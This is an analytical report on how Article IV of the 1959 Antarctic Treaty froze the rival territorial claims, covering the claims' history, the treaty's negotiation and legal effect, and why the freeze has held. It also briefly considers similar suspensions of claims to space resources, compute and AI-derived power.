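# The Antarctic Treaty's freeze of territorial claims as a model for suspending contested claims in the AI era

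## What was suspended in Antarctica in 1959, and what would be a comparable claim in the AI era?

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959, and it took effect on 23 June 1961. It reserves the area south of 60° south latitude for peaceful purposes, chiefly scientific research, and 58 states now belong to it. When it was signed, seven states claimed sovereignty over parts of Antarctica, and three of them claimed much of the same ground. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims but reserved a right to make their own. Article IV preserved all these positions and barred the parties from strengthening them through anything they did while the treaty was in force. This suspension of claims, often called a freeze, differs from a settlement, which is an agreement or judgment that decides who owns the disputed thing.

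Progress in artificial intelligence has raised the question of whether suspending claims could work outside Antarctica. If AI makes the resources of space accessible, or concentrates computing capacity and political power in a few hands, governments and companies may quarrel over things whose value nobody yet knows and whose ownership no accepted rule decides. Antarctica was in roughly that condition in the 1940s, and the governments involved turned to suspending claims only after several attempts to settle them had failed.

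### Seven claims and two reservations

Britain made the first formal claim in July 1908, when it placed South Georgia, the South Orkney, South Shetland and Sandwich Islands, and Graham Land on the Antarctic mainland under the governor of the Falkland Islands. Six other states followed over the next four decades. Most of them claimed a sector, a wedge between two lines of longitude that narrows towards the South Pole.

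| Claimant state | Date | Area | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1908, redefined 1917 | 20° W to 80° W | Discovery and formal possession between 1775 and 1843; later administration, including whaling licences |
| New Zealand | 1923 | 160° E to 150° W | British exploration; a British order put the sector under New Zealand's governor-general |
| France | 1924 | Adélie Land, a narrow wedge inside the Australian sector | Jules Dumont d'Urville's discovery of the coast in 1840 |
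| Australia | 1933 | 45° E to 160° E, apart from Adélie Land | Douglas Mawson's expeditions of 1929–31; transfer from Britain |
| Norway | 1931 (Peter I Island) and 1939 (Queen Maud Land) | For Queen Maud Land, 20° W to 45° E | Norwegian exploration, with whaling as the main interest |
| Chile | 1940 | 53° W to 90° W | Inheritance from the Spanish Empire; nearness to South America |
| Argentina | 1940s | 25° W to 74° W | Inheritance from Spain; nearness; a weather station on Laurie Island since 1904 |

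None of these grounds was secure. International law let a state acquire land that belonged to nobody, but only through effective occupation, meaning actual possession and continuing administration on the spot. *At the Brink of Doomsday*, a book chapter on disputed and shared territories, points out that no claimant had tried to govern continuously in Antarctica before claiming it. The claimants replied that the harsh climate lowered the standard. They cited Max Huber, the arbitrator in the Island of Palmas case of 1928, who had written that displays of sovereignty vary with time and place. On that view, exploration, markers or a research station might be enough.

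Britain set out its case most fully in its pleading to the International Court of Justice, *Application Instituting Proceedings Against the Republic of Chile* (1955). The pleading began with James Cook's landing on South Georgia in 1775, followed by the naval officers and sealing captains who planted flags and took possession in the king's name. It then listed acts of government, such as a 1906 ordinance that required a licence for whaling and charged a royalty on each whale. It also credited a British officer, Edward Bransfield, with the first sighting of the Antarctic peninsula, on 30 January 1820. But *At the Brink of Doomsday* dates the Russian commander Fabian Gottlieb von Bellingshausen's sighting of the continent to two days earlier. *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (Muntean, 2025) reports that the United States credits the American sealer Nathaniel Palmer with finding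 Antarctica, also in 1820. Discovery was a poor basis for deciding title because three countries could each claim to have made it in the same year.

The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula, the arm of land that reaches towards South America. *The Antarctic Settlement of 1959* (Hayton, 1960) notes that the British claim covered the whole Argentine sector and all but the westernmost ten degrees of the Chilean one. All three states claimed the land between 53° W and 74° W. Formal claims conflicted nowhere else on the continent. The British called the peninsula Graham Land, the Chileans O'Higgins Land and the Argentines San Martín Land. The boundaries also shifted. Argentine official maps moved the western limit of the country's sector from 68°34′ W to 74° W within about two years, according to *Recent Argentine and Chilean Decrees Relating to the Antarctic*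 (1948).

No country had claimed the large sector from 90° W to 150° W. Its coast was so hard to reach that nobody had landed there before 1960. Hayton wrote that the existing claimants would have welcomed an American claim to it, because that would have implied that sectors were a valid way to claim land.

The United States declined to do so, at least in public. In 1924 Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes had stated that discovery, even with a formal taking of possession, gave no valid title unless actual settlement followed. From 1934, as Muntean recounts, the United States also expressly reserved whatever rights it or its citizens might have acquired. It could therefore reject everyone else's claim and still keep a basis of claim, meaning grounds on which a state that has made no claim might later make one. It quietly built up those grounds between 1936 and 1958. In 1938 Secretary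 of State Cordell Hull advised the explorer Lincoln Ellsworth that he might, as a private citizen, claim newly discovered land for the United States, but refused to put the advice in writing.

The Soviet Union came later and took a similar position. According to Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice*, three of the four active Soviet bases stood on territory that Australia claimed by the time of the 1959 conference.

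### Why the dispute was dangerous

If title rested on displays of authority, even a hut or a postmark could be evidence of sovereignty, and a government that failed to object could seem to have accepted a rival's claim. In January 1934 the British ambassador in Washington complained that an American expedition had opened a post office and used American stamps in the area that Britain and New Zealand claimed. He added that nobody had applied for a wireless licence. In reply, the State Department thanked New Zealand for helping the expeditions and reserved all American rights.

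In the dispute over the peninsula, the same reasoning led states to use their navies. Keesing's *Argentine and Chilean Claims to British Antarctica* (1948) recorded that in one southern summer Chile's president inaugurated an army base in the South Shetlands, Argentine warships held a demonstration in waters that Britain regarded as its own, and Britain sent the cruiser HMS Nigeria to the Falklands. Argentina and Chile disagreed about the border between their sectors but agreed to defend their Antarctic rights together.

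That winter the three governments looked for a way to avoid a repeat. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, first proposed to his Argentine counterpart that both countries send no naval patrols and build no new bases in the disputed area during the coming season, according to an editorial note to a telegram by Douglas (1948), the American ambassador in London. The Argentine minister agreed on condition that Chile took part. The final commitment was narrower and left out the promise to build no new bases. In the text printed in *Territorial Claims in the Antarctic*, which the Foreign Office released on 18 January 1949, each government informed the others that it foresaw "no need to send warships south of latitude 60°" that season, apart from customary routine movements.

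Chile wanted the United States to join the three governments' declaration. The United States preferred a parallel but separate statement, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy in Chile* (1948), and announced that it planned to send no vessels that season. The three governments renewed their declaration every year until the treaty took effect in 1961.

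The naval declaration limited what the parties could physically do, but it did not change the legal value of a landing party or a new hut. Both of the serious clashes came after it. In February 1952, Argentines at Hope Bay, near the tip of the peninsula, fired warning shots over the heads of a British group trying to set up a station. A year later, an Argentine expedition put up a hut on Deception Island, near a new British base. The Colonial Office in London called this "aggression" that justified force in self-defence. *At the Brink of Doomsday* reports that a British warship, HMS Snipe, then brought fifteen marines and two police officers to take down the hut and arrest the two men in it. Crowds protested in Buenos Aires.

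Nobody died in either incident, and the hut had no military value. Britain's reaction makes sense only because tolerating the hut might have weakened its case in a later dispute over title. A promise about warships did not reduce that risk.

### Two ways of settling it, and why they failed

The United States proposed putting Antarctica under common control. In January 1948, *The Secretary of the Interior (Krug) to the Acting Secretary of State* (Krug, 1948) backed a special trusteeship, under which several countries would administer the continent jointly within the framework of the United Nations. By August the State Department was suggesting "some form of internationalisation" to the seven claimant states, in the words of the press report *Eight Power Control Of Antarctica Proposed By America*. One version was a condominium, in which the participants would hold sovereignty together. The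 eight powers were the claimants and the United States, and the plan did not include the Soviet Union.

Britain accepted the proposal in principle, New Zealand was willing to discuss it, and the other five refused. Australia's ambassador told the secretary of state that his country's right had been unchallenged and that it had never seen a need for international administration, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* (1948). "Unchallenged" overstated Australia's position, since the United States had never recognised the claim. But no other state claimed the Australian sector, so Australia would have given up sole title to a very large territory to settle a dispute on the other side of the continent.

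Chile had a dispute to settle, but it refused as well. The American ambassador in Santiago, Bowers (1948), summarised its reasons in *The Ambassador in Chile (Bowers) to the Secretary of State*. Chile relied on its decree of 1940 and on the inter-American defence treaty of 1947. It also cited Spitsbergen, the Arctic archipelago that states had once treated as open to all and that later came under Norwegian sovereignty. Chile considered Spitsbergen a failed condominium and compared its own position in Antarctica to Norway's position there. The foreign minister, Germán Riesco, added that no Chilean government could abandon the claim "without serious collision with public opinion".

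Both refusals point to the same defect in internationalisation, which required governments to give up something definite for a share in an administration that did not yet exist, over land whose worth nobody could estimate. States with strong claims had little to gain from this, while those whose claims were weak but popular risked losing a great deal at home. The idea nevertheless survived in Washington, where Boggs (1957), in *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat*, was still circulating studies of a condominium and of a United Nations trusteeship nine years later.

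Britain preferred to have a court settle its disputes with Argentina and Chile, and in December 1947 it offered to take them to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court in The Hague. *Antarctic Claims*, which reprints the correspondence, dates the two refusals to 28 and 31 January 1948. In May 1955, after the incidents at Hope Bay and Deception Island, Britain filed a separate case against each country without their agreement. The court can hear a dispute between states only if both have consented. Chile replied in July that the application was unfounded and the court had no jurisdiction, and Argentina refused in August, according to the court's summary in *Antarctica (United Kingdom v. Argentina)*. On 16 March 1956 the judges removed both cases from their list without considering who owned the territory.

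*At the Brink of Doomsday* argues that a judgment might have clarified how the law of territorial acquisition applied to a continent that nobody could properly occupy. Without one, the rules, and therefore every claim, would stay uncertain indefinitely. One can add that a judgment on the merits carried a risk for states that were not in court. If the judges had insisted on real settlement, as Hughes did, their reasoning would have undermined all seven claims, and if they had accepted flags and whaling licences as sufficient, it would have shown every other state how to make a claim.

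### How suspension won

Chile suggested freezing Antarctic claims in 1948, eleven years before the treaty. In July of that year Caspar Green, a State Department official, travelled to Santiago to discuss the American plan. Julio Escudero Guzmán, a law professor who advised the Chilean foreign ministry, suggested instead that the interested states issue a joint declaration freezing their existing legal rights and interests for five or ten years, according to the editorial notes to Hulley (1949), in *Memorandum of Conversation*. Chile formally proposed this in an official note that October. The parties would exchange scientific data and declare that bases and expeditions south of 60°S could not strengthen future claims. The agreement would last five years or more, so that governments could study a final solution.

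The Escudero plan addressed the problem that the naval declaration had left alone. States could still build and explore, but doing so would no longer strengthen their legal position, and a government that ignored a rival's hut would not weaken its own. The plan also didn't ask any state to renounce a claim, the demand that had caused the American plan to fail. Escudero meant the plan as a pause before a settlement, so he deliberately kept its term short.

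The United States hesitated for almost a decade. In March 1949 Benjamin Hulley, who ran the State Department's northern European division, told a British diplomat that the department was basing a modified plan of scientific cooperation on the Chilean proposal, but he did not know whether it would adopt the moratorium on claims. He also said the United States was still considering announcing its own claim, perhaps that year, though he worried that this might provoke an immediate Soviet claim and irritate the existing claimants. In January 1950 the State Department gave Chile a draft of the agreement. That year the Soviet government told the claimant states that it would not recognise any Antarctic arrangement made without it, and the talks produced no agreement.

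The next step came during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958 and had Antarctica as one of its main subjects. The participating governments reached an informal understanding that, for the duration of the programme, doing research and building stations would not affect territorial claims. Twelve states took part in Antarctica and had built more than fifty stations by the end. The United States built one at the South Pole, where most of the claimed sectors meet, and the Soviet Union built one near the point of the continent farthest from the sea. Under the ordinary rules, these stations would have been strong evidence for a future claim.

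The understanding worked, but only for eighteen months. Argentina and Chile had expected the visitors to dismantle their installations afterwards. Instead, the United States proposed another year of research, and the Soviet Union said it would keep its bases until its studies were complete. Dozens of new stations now stood on disputed land. Hayton pointed out that the gentlemen's agreement lapsed with the Geophysical Year, so from 1 January 1959 activities in Antarctica again earned "full credit" towards claims until a treaty entered into force.

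The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) shows that in early 1958 the military chiefs were pressing for territorial claims in Antarctica before the Soviet Union made one. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, wanted to claim every area to which the United States had any legitimate title. Paul Daniels, the diplomat in charge of Antarctic policy, answered that a very broad claim would cause conflict with friendly countries. He expected the Soviets to stay in Antarctica whatever happened, and thought an international regime would at least allow others to watch them. He proposed to reaffirm all American rights and invite the interested governments to a conference. He noted that if the conference failed, the United States would still have restated its position.

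President Eisenhower took Daniels's side. Muntean quotes the reasoning for inviting the Soviet Union, whose people were already in Antarctica: "Failure to invite them would not cause them to leave." On 2 May 1958 the United States sent invitations to the eleven other countries that had worked in Antarctica during the Geophysical Year.

Historians weigh the causes of this change differently. Muntean attributes it to the Geophysical Year, which had shown that rivals could cooperate on disputed land, and to the United States finally adopting Escudero's idea. *Thirty-Seven Degrees Frigid* (2003), an article on relations between Washington and Santiago, treats American acceptance of the Chilean plan more as a necessity to avoid further disputes with governments that would not renounce sovereignty. The January 1958 record fits the second account at least as well as the first. Daniels spoke mostly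 about allies and Soviet bases, and he saw the Geophysical Year chiefly as a reason not to announce a claim while it lasted.

Representatives of the twelve states held sixty confidential meetings in Washington from June 1958 to October 1959. Beck (1985) used the papers of George Dufek, an American admiral, to describe these meetings in *Preparatory meetings for the Antarctic Treaty, 1958–59*. The talks ended without an agreed draft but narrowed the disagreements a good deal.

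The article on claims met resistance from several sides. The Soviet Union at first objected to the American draft, but over lunch at the Soviet embassy on 11 May 1959, Ambassador Mikhail Menshikov told Daniels that there had apparently been a misunderstanding. Daniels's account, the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959), describes the Soviets as impressed by how similar the two countries' positions were. Both rejected all claims and wanted to keep their options open. After two more meetings that week, Daniels concluded that only two differences remained, over which states could join later and how to settle disputes.

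France objected later and from the opposite direction. On 16 October 1959, the day after the formal conference opened, its delegation circulated a version of Article IV without paragraph 1(c), which protected states that did not recognise others' claims. France accepted wording that preserved its own claim but did not want to preserve other countries' right to reject it. *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation* (Phleger, 1959) reports that the American side had called the paragraph essential. The United States would accept protection for claimants if states that refused to recognise their claims received matching protection. The signed treaty includes that protection.

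In early November, the conference considered an interim agreement to operate until the treaty took effect. Chile, which had proposed the freeze, opposed the agreement as a provisional treaty that would bypass its parliament, according to Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*. Ratification by all twelve states took until June 1961, with Argentina, Australia and Chile last. The US Senate approved the treaty by 66 votes to 21. Some American opponents distrusted the Soviet Union, and some were frustrated that their country had never claimed a share of the continent.

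Escudero had proposed suspending claims for five or ten years, with a settlement to follow. Article IV, as signed, has no expiry date, and the treaty never requires the parties to decide who owns Antarctica.

### Comparable claims in the AI era

The comparison with AI requires four terms. Compute means both the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems and the amount of calculation they perform. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that decades of progress happen in years or less. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others if it chooses.

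Few published works compare Antarctica with AI directly, and the grouping below is this report's own. Claims to resources in space, such as minerals on the Moon or asteroids, most closely resemble the Antarctic claims. Hardly anyone can exploit these resources today, their value is uncertain, and an intelligence explosion could make them reachable within a few years.

Claims to compute are different because chips and data centres already have owners. The likely dispute is over who may control that capacity, how much any one actor may hold, and whether others are entitled to a share.

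Claims to political or military power gained through AI are the least like territorial claims. A company or government might say that its lead in AGI gives it the right to set terms for everyone else, and its rivals might reject that right. They could agree, as in 1959, that the lead creates no entitlement, but a decisive strategic advantage would still give its holder power over those who had agreed to disregard it. The hut on Deception Island, by contrast, mattered almost entirely as evidence for a claim, so agreeing to disregard that evidence removed most of the hut's importance.

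## How does Article IV keep a claim alive without letting it advance?

The hut on Deception Island could serve as evidence because international law ties ownership of land to what governments do there. Article IV suspends that link in Antarctica.

### The ordinary rule

Lawyers traditionally list five ways a state can acquire territory: occupation, prescription, cession, conquest and accretion. Bernhardt (1975), in *Sovereignty in Antarctica*, treats occupation as the main one for a continent that belonged to nobody. Discovery alone gives an inchoate title, a temporary right of priority that lapses unless effective occupation follows. Jurists never agreed on how long this right lasts. The French writer Paul Fauchille allowed one year and others allowed twenty-five years, while the Soviet professor Kalesnik held that Russia's Antarctic discoveries were still valid after more than 130.

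Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century jurist, defended the rule by arguing that no nation may shut others out of land it cannot use. In practice, the rule rewarded activity. Between 1928 and 1933, three decisions on remote territories (Palmas, Clipperton Island and Eastern Greenland) shifted the emphasis from physically possessing land to performing government functions.

Inaction could also weaken a state's claim. Under prescription, a state can gain another's territory through long possession that the other does not contest, and a court may treat silence about a rival's acts as consent, known as acquiescence. In 1962 the International Court of Justice awarded the temple of Preah Vihear to Cambodia, largely because Thailand had failed for decades to object to a map that placed the temple on the Cambodian side.

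### The text, clause by clause

The first of Article IV's two paragraphs limits what anyone may infer from the treaty itself, and the second limits what they may infer from later conduct.

The treaty lets scientists from every party work anywhere in Antarctica and lets inspectors enter any station. A government that accepts this on land it calls its own might seem to have given the land up, so claimant states needed the protection of paragraph 1. Paragraph 1(a) of the registered text, the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), states that no provision amounts to a renunciation of "previously asserted rights of or claims to territorial sovereignty".

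The United States and the Soviet Union had asserted no claims, so paragraph 1(a) did not protect them. Paragraph 1(b) protects "any basis of claim", whether it arises from the acts of a state or of its citizens, from renunciation and "diminution", or partial loss. Gillian Triggs, in *The Antarctic Treaty System*, explains that this wording covers claims that explorers made on behalf of a government that never ratified them. Such claims were weak under the ordinary rule, because only states can acquire territory and a government has to endorse its citizens' acts promptly. The United States had not endorsed the claims of Richard Byrd, the American naval officer who explored Antarctica by air. In 1929 a Scottish newspaper remarked that Byrd had seen the land "as we all have seen the moon". Paragraph 1(b) preserves whatever value flights like Byrd's had as evidence without adding to it, and the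 phrase "which it may have" leaves open whether they had any.

Bernhardt suggests that "may have" could also refer to the future, so that the clause would protect grounds for a claim that a state develops while the treaty is in force. The conditional verb in the French version gives him some support. But his reading would leave paragraph 2 with almost no effect, and the phrase more naturally means that the other signatories were not conceding that any basis of claim existed.

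Paragraph 1(c) preserves each party's position on the "recognition or non-recognition" of other states' claims. France tried to remove this clause in October 1959. The treaty obliges every party to give the others advance notice of its expeditions, and without paragraph 1(c) a claimant might present another party's notice as a request for permission. Triggs points out that the clause also protects recognition that states have already given. Australia, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom recognise one another's claims, and the treaty leaves that recognition unchanged.

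Paragraph 2 covers conduct since the treaty took effect on 23 June 1961. No act while the treaty is in force can be a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying a claim" or create any right of sovereignty. The three verbs apply to states in different positions. A country without a claim cannot base one on a new station, and a claimant cannot use a new station to strengthen its claim. A country that rejects the claim cannot cite its own unhindered work as proof that the claimant does not govern.

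International courts have a comparable device for territorial disputes. They may fix a critical date and give little weight to what the parties did afterwards to improve their case. In Antarctica, the governments set such a date by agreement, before any court took up the dispute.

If a rival's station creates no rights, a government does not acquiesce in anything by failing to protest it. Article IV(2) is harder to apply to the silence itself, because it covers "acts or activities" and a failure to protest is arguably neither.

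The second sentence of paragraph 2 forbids any "new claim, or enlargement of an existing claim" while the treaty is in force. The United States therefore keeps its basis of claim but cannot use it to assert one. Arguably, the ban also keeps rights based on old discoveries from lapsing, because a government can hardly lose a right by failing to use it while a treaty forbids it to.

The only thing Article IV prohibits is asserting a new or enlarged territorial claim. It does not stop governments from building, exploring, flying or staying through the winter. The treaty's limits on activity, such as its bans on military bases and nuclear explosions, are in other articles.

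### How three kinds of state can sign the same words

In 1959, Australia had a claim to a large part of the continent. The United States had no claim but said that it could make one. Belgium had no claim and recognised nobody else's. Article IV explicitly protects all three positions, according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023).

Australia could tell its parliament that the treaty left its sovereignty intact and that foreign scientists were working in its territory under an agreement it had chosen to join. The United States could tell the Senate that it had kept every right it had earned since the 1820s and had recognised no other country's claim. Belgium could report that it had gained access to the whole continent without accepting anyone's claim to any of it.

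Each country also gave something up. Australia could no longer improve its title by occupying its sector more thoroughly, the United States could no longer turn its many expeditions into a claim, and Belgium could no longer argue that years of free foreign activity had shown the claims to be invalid. Each government could defend these losses at home more easily than a renunciation, because it could point out that its rivals were bound in the same way.

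Triggs calls the words of Article IV "circuitous and ambiguous" and thinks their obscurity helps explain their success. She quotes another lawyer's description of the article as a "purgatory of ambiguity". That description is fair on ownership, since the text is consistent with seven owners or none. But paragraph 2 is clear that a new station will neither help nor harm anyone's case, and this precision about conduct allowed governments to leave ownership vague.

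### A station in the Australian sector

Tucker Scully, in *The Development of the Antarctic Treaty System*, describes the treaty as "bifocal", meaning that a claimant and a non-claimant can look at the same activity and each find it consistent with its own legal position. His example is an American scientist working in the sector that New Zealand claims. The same reasoning applies on a larger scale if a treaty party that recognises no Antarctic claims builds a year-round research station on the coast of the Australian sector.

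| Question | Australia's answer | The builder's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the ground? | Australia | Nobody |
| Why may the station be there? | By joining the treaty, Australia consented to research by other parties | The builder authorised its own nationals and needed no one else's consent |
| Why do the treaty's rules apply to it? | Australia's consent depends on them | The builder accepted them for its own activities |
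| What does the station prove about ownership? | Nothing | Nothing |

The two governments disagree about everything except the last row and the conclusion that the work may go ahead.

Under the ordinary rule, forty years of operation would have been strong evidence for the builder, showing possession, regular government activity and Australia's failure to stop it. Under Article IV, the builder cannot use any of this, and Australia cannot argue that the builder recognised its sovereignty by sending notice of its plans. The rule also applies to Australia's own stations. Australia opened Mawson, the oldest of them, in 1954, so at most the station's first seven years can support the Australian claim.

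The station still changes a good deal in practice. It occupies scarce ice-free ground, and perhaps the only good landing place for some distance, so another country that wants the site will find it taken. Its staff learn the local weather, ice and routes. Some equipment has uses beyond research, which don't depend on who owns the land. Szpak (2025), in *Antarctic Security and Adequacy of Legal Regulations*, reports that Chinese military specialists helped build a pier and a high-frequency radar in 2007–08 at Zhongshan, a Chinese station on the coast that Australia claims. China acknowledged the work at home but left it out of its reports under the treaty.

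A station can also help a country gain political influence, though it gives the country no title to territory. A country that joined after the original signatories can vote at treaty meetings only while it conducts "substantial scientific research activity", and the treaty lists establishing a station as an example.

Australian officials understood this difference before they signed. Triggs writes that they did not expect the Soviet Union to dismantle the bases it had built in Australia's sector during the International Geophysical Year. She thinks their permanence may have led Australia to see wider governance as the better way to protect its interests. Australia had no practical way to remove the bases, but Article IV could at least keep them from giving the Soviet Union title.

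### A crime at the station

A prosecution cannot wait decades for ownership to be decided. Suppose a mechanic at the station stabs a visiting geologist. If the station is on Australian territory, Australian law applies there. The law of the country that built the station may apply to the mechanic as its citizen or employee. The geologist's country may want to prosecute as well.

Article VIII settles only part of this. It gives a person's own country exclusive jurisdiction over inspectors, scientists exchanged between the parties' expeditions or stations, and staff who accompany either group, for what they do while in Antarctica to carry out their functions. If the attacker were an exchanged scientist acting within those terms, only his own government could try him, regardless of who ran the station or the victim's nationality.

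This rule does not cover a mechanic whom the builder hired directly. For anyone it does not cover, Article VIII uses the same technique as Article IV and leaves the parties' positions on jurisdiction unchanged. If two governments both want the case, they must "immediately consult together" to find a solution both can accept. The treaty sets no deadline and no rule for who prevails if they fail to agree.

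In practice, the suspect's home country usually takes the case. Triggs reports that claimant states have routinely applied their Antarctic laws only to their own nationals. The United States does its own policing at McMurdo, its main station, which stands in the sector that New Zealand claims. According to Reason's *What Happens If There's a Murder in Antarctica?* (2026), the station's manager must be a special deputy US marshal. So if the mechanic were a citizen of the builder's country, he would probably face a court there. If he came from a third country, that country, the builder's country and Australia could each argue that it had jurisdiction.

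The death of Rodney Marks in May 2000 showed how little these rules cover. Marks, an Australian who worked for an American observatory, died at the US station at the South Pole. Article VIII assigns jurisdiction over people for their own acts, so with no suspect, it gave no country the task of investigating his death. New Zealand took jurisdiction because it had his body, according to HowStuffWorks' *Who's in Charge of Investigating Deaths in Antarctica?*. The autopsy found a lethal amount of methanol, and the leading theory is that he drank bad liquor. The investigation found no clear evidence of foul play and led to no arrests.

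Chatham, in a law-journal article on the Marks case, argues that the parties should adopt a more flexible scheme before a more serious dispute threatens their cooperation. Hemmings, a specialist interviewed by HowStuffWorks, expects governments to cooperate over a grave crime and perhaps agree that one of them should take the case. The Marks case fits either view, since nobody contested New Zealand's role. But New Zealand got the case because it had the body, and a government holding a suspect might refuse to hand him over.

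### What the article leaves in place

The treaty prevents states from making new claims or enlarging old ones, but the seven existing claims survive, as do the laws governments have passed for their sectors. The Australian Antarctic Territory is officially an external territory of Australia, as LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers, notes. In February 2025 a committee of the Parliament of Australia (2025) published a report titled *Australia's Antarctic Territory*. Many popular accounts nonetheless treat the claims as void. Reason, for example, wrote in March 2026 that under the treaty "no state can claim sovereignty over the frozen continent".

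These laws can cause trouble when someone tries to enforce them against foreigners. Australia had declared a whale sanctuary in the waters off its Antarctic sector and applied its legislation to foreign ships. An animal welfare group, Humane Society International, sued a Japanese company that had taken more than 400 minke whales there. In 2008 the Federal Court of Australia declared the whaling illegal and ordered the company to stop. Japan does not recognise the Australian claim, and the Australian government chose not to enforce the order.

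Triggs thinks enforcement would have breached Article VIII. That seems too strong, because whalers are neither inspectors nor exchanged scientists, and she herself describes jurisdiction over other foreigners as unresolved. She is more convincing on the political risks. Enforcement might have encouraged other claimants to apply their laws to foreigners, and it might have brought the dispute before an international court, where she thinks Article IV would have given Australia little protection. Australia held back more out of prudence than because of any clear rule, and a future government could judge the risks differently. Szpak, citing another scholar, reports that Australia has recently asserted a general territorial basis for jurisdiction, while other claimants rely on people's nationality.

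The treaty's members do not own Antarctica jointly, and no state claims that they do. Some encyclopedias call it a condominium, but that was the American plan that failed in 1948. Jacobsson's *Building the International Legal Framework for Antarctica* describes the draft, under which a commission would have been "the actual government" of the continent and would have decided matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. The 1959 treaty created no such government. Its members meet and recommend measures, which take effect only when every state with a vote has approved them. The claimants regard most of Antarctica as having seven separate owners, while most other states think it has none.

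The treaty also does not define "enlargement". A coastal state normally has rights over the sea and seabed next to its land, and the law of the sea has greatly extended those rights since 1959. Australia now claims a zone of 200 nautical miles off its Antarctic coast. If such rights follow automatically from owning the land, the zone is part of Australia's original claim. If each is a separate assertion of sovereign rights, the zone is new and Article IV forbids it. Triggs finds the first view strongly arguable for the seabed but concedes that Australia's other maritime claims are open to attack. It is also unclear whether the claimants' later submissions on the seabed, or Norway's 2015 statement about how far its claim extends, count as enlargement.

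Finally, a treaty binds only the states that join it. Westermeyer, writing when only thirteen states had a vote in the treaty's meetings, noted that outside countries recognised neither the territorial claims nor the members' special status. An outsider could announce a claim without breaking Article IV. The parties have promised to make "appropriate efforts" to stop anyone acting against the treaty's principles, but that promise does not bind non-members. They have partly closed this gap through later agreements. Triggs points out that members of the 1980 convention on Antarctic marine life must observe Article IV among themselves, even if they never joined the Antarctic Treaty.

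### Legal effect and physical effect

Article IV cancels the legal effect of what states do in Antarctica, but not the physical effect. The difference seldom matters while the treaty lasts, because no one is deciding who owns the land, but it would matter a great deal if the treaty ended.

Bernhardt argued that stations built under the treaty could support claims once the treaty ended. He relied on a general rule, also found in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, that the end of a treaty frees the parties from performing it but does not undo what they have already carried out. For example, a border fixed by a treaty stays fixed after the treaty ends. Building a station is a completed act, so on his view it survives the treaty and the station's owner can base a claim on it. He advised governments to make a fresh declaration at that point and send new teams, to separate the station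 from its past.

The wording of paragraph 2 counts against him. Its first sentence denies legal value to acts "taking place while the present Treaty is in force". That phrase limits which acts the rule covers, but not how long the rule lasts. On this reading, a station built in 1975 would still lack legal value after the treaty ended. The ban on new claims, by contrast, applies only while the treaty is in force. The Vienna Convention also preserves any "legal situation" created by performing a treaty, which arguably includes the station's lack of legal value.

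But Bernhardt's practical point holds even if his reading of the law is wrong. Once the treaty ended, the ordinary rule would apply again, and occupation would count from the first day. A state with buildings, fuel, an airstrip and trained staff already in place could start occupying its site at once, without citing anything it had done before. A rival with an older and better claim on paper might need several summers to build its own station, and would have to build it elsewhere.

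## Why has the freeze held since 1961?

Bernhardt's view remains untested because the treaty is still in force. It has grown from 12 parties to 58, and 29 of them vote in its meetings as Consultative Parties. Muntean points out that no state has made a new territorial claim and that no claimant has restricted what others do in its sector. Nothing like the clashes at Hope Bay and Deception Island has happened since.

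Lawyers, diplomats and political scientists give at least six explanations for why the freeze has held, and most writers combine several. The six conditions they cite have all existed in Antarctica for most of the period since 1961, so it is hard to tell from the treaty's survival alone which of them mattered. Cases where one condition was missing provide better evidence.

### Little worth extracting

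A freeze is easy to respect if nobody can make money by breaking it. Muntean partly relies on this explanation. He notes that in January 1939 a State Department report to President Roosevelt listed valuable minerals and fuels among five reasons to consider an American claim. Those resources are still largely unproven and would be very difficult and expensive to extract.

The history of Svalbard, the Arctic archipelago that Chile cited in 1948 as a failed condominium, supports the same view. *At the Brink of Doomsday* recounts that an 1872 agreement let people of any nationality hunt, trade or mine there, but no state could claim sovereignty. This worked while few people wanted anything from the islands. Around 1900 prospectors found coal, and companies from Europe and the United States began to dispute the same ground, with no court or land registry to decide between them. After the First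 World War other states accepted Norwegian sovereignty, on condition that their citizens kept equal access.

Antarctica's low economic value cannot explain why the clashes there stopped. Nobody could mine the Antarctic Peninsula in 1953 either, yet Britain sent marines to remove a hut from a nearby island. At most, low value explains why no party has since been tempted to leave the treaty.

If the freeze has held because states found little in Antarctica that they could profitably take, a profitable find should put it under strain. Krill, small crustaceans caught in the Southern Ocean, offer a partial test. OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026) identifies marine life as China's main current economic interest in the region. According to Daily Maverick (2026), the krill catch reached its highest level in decades after China and Russia blocked a conservation measure.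 Governments have argued about catch limits, but none has responded with a new territorial claim. The test is only partial because states can fish for krill without owning the nearest coast, and the treaty leaves rights on the high seas untouched. Mining would be a harder test, but the parties banned it in 1991.

### Two superpowers that preferred an open continent

The United States and the Soviet Union could each have broken up any arrangement they disliked. Muntean argues that the United States came to see more benefit in a continent without owners than in owning a sector. In 1958, President Eisenhower approved a policy directive whose aims for Antarctica included keeping military activity out, securing access for all countries and setting uniform rules for any future use of resources. The directive did not list acquiring territory as an aim. An American claim could have covered only part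 of Antarctica, and it would have undermined the American argument for free access to the rest.

Each superpower also wanted to keep the other from using the continent. In American press coverage from 1959 quoted by Beck, a missile-industry magazine warned of a "Red threat from Antarctica" and The New York Times warned of a Soviet "Antarctic Albania" with launching pads aimed at the Southern Hemisphere. Beck adds that military experts might have dismissed such language, given the limited range of the submarines and missiles of the time. If they were right, each side gave up little by agreeing to the ban, because it could hardly have used a base there.

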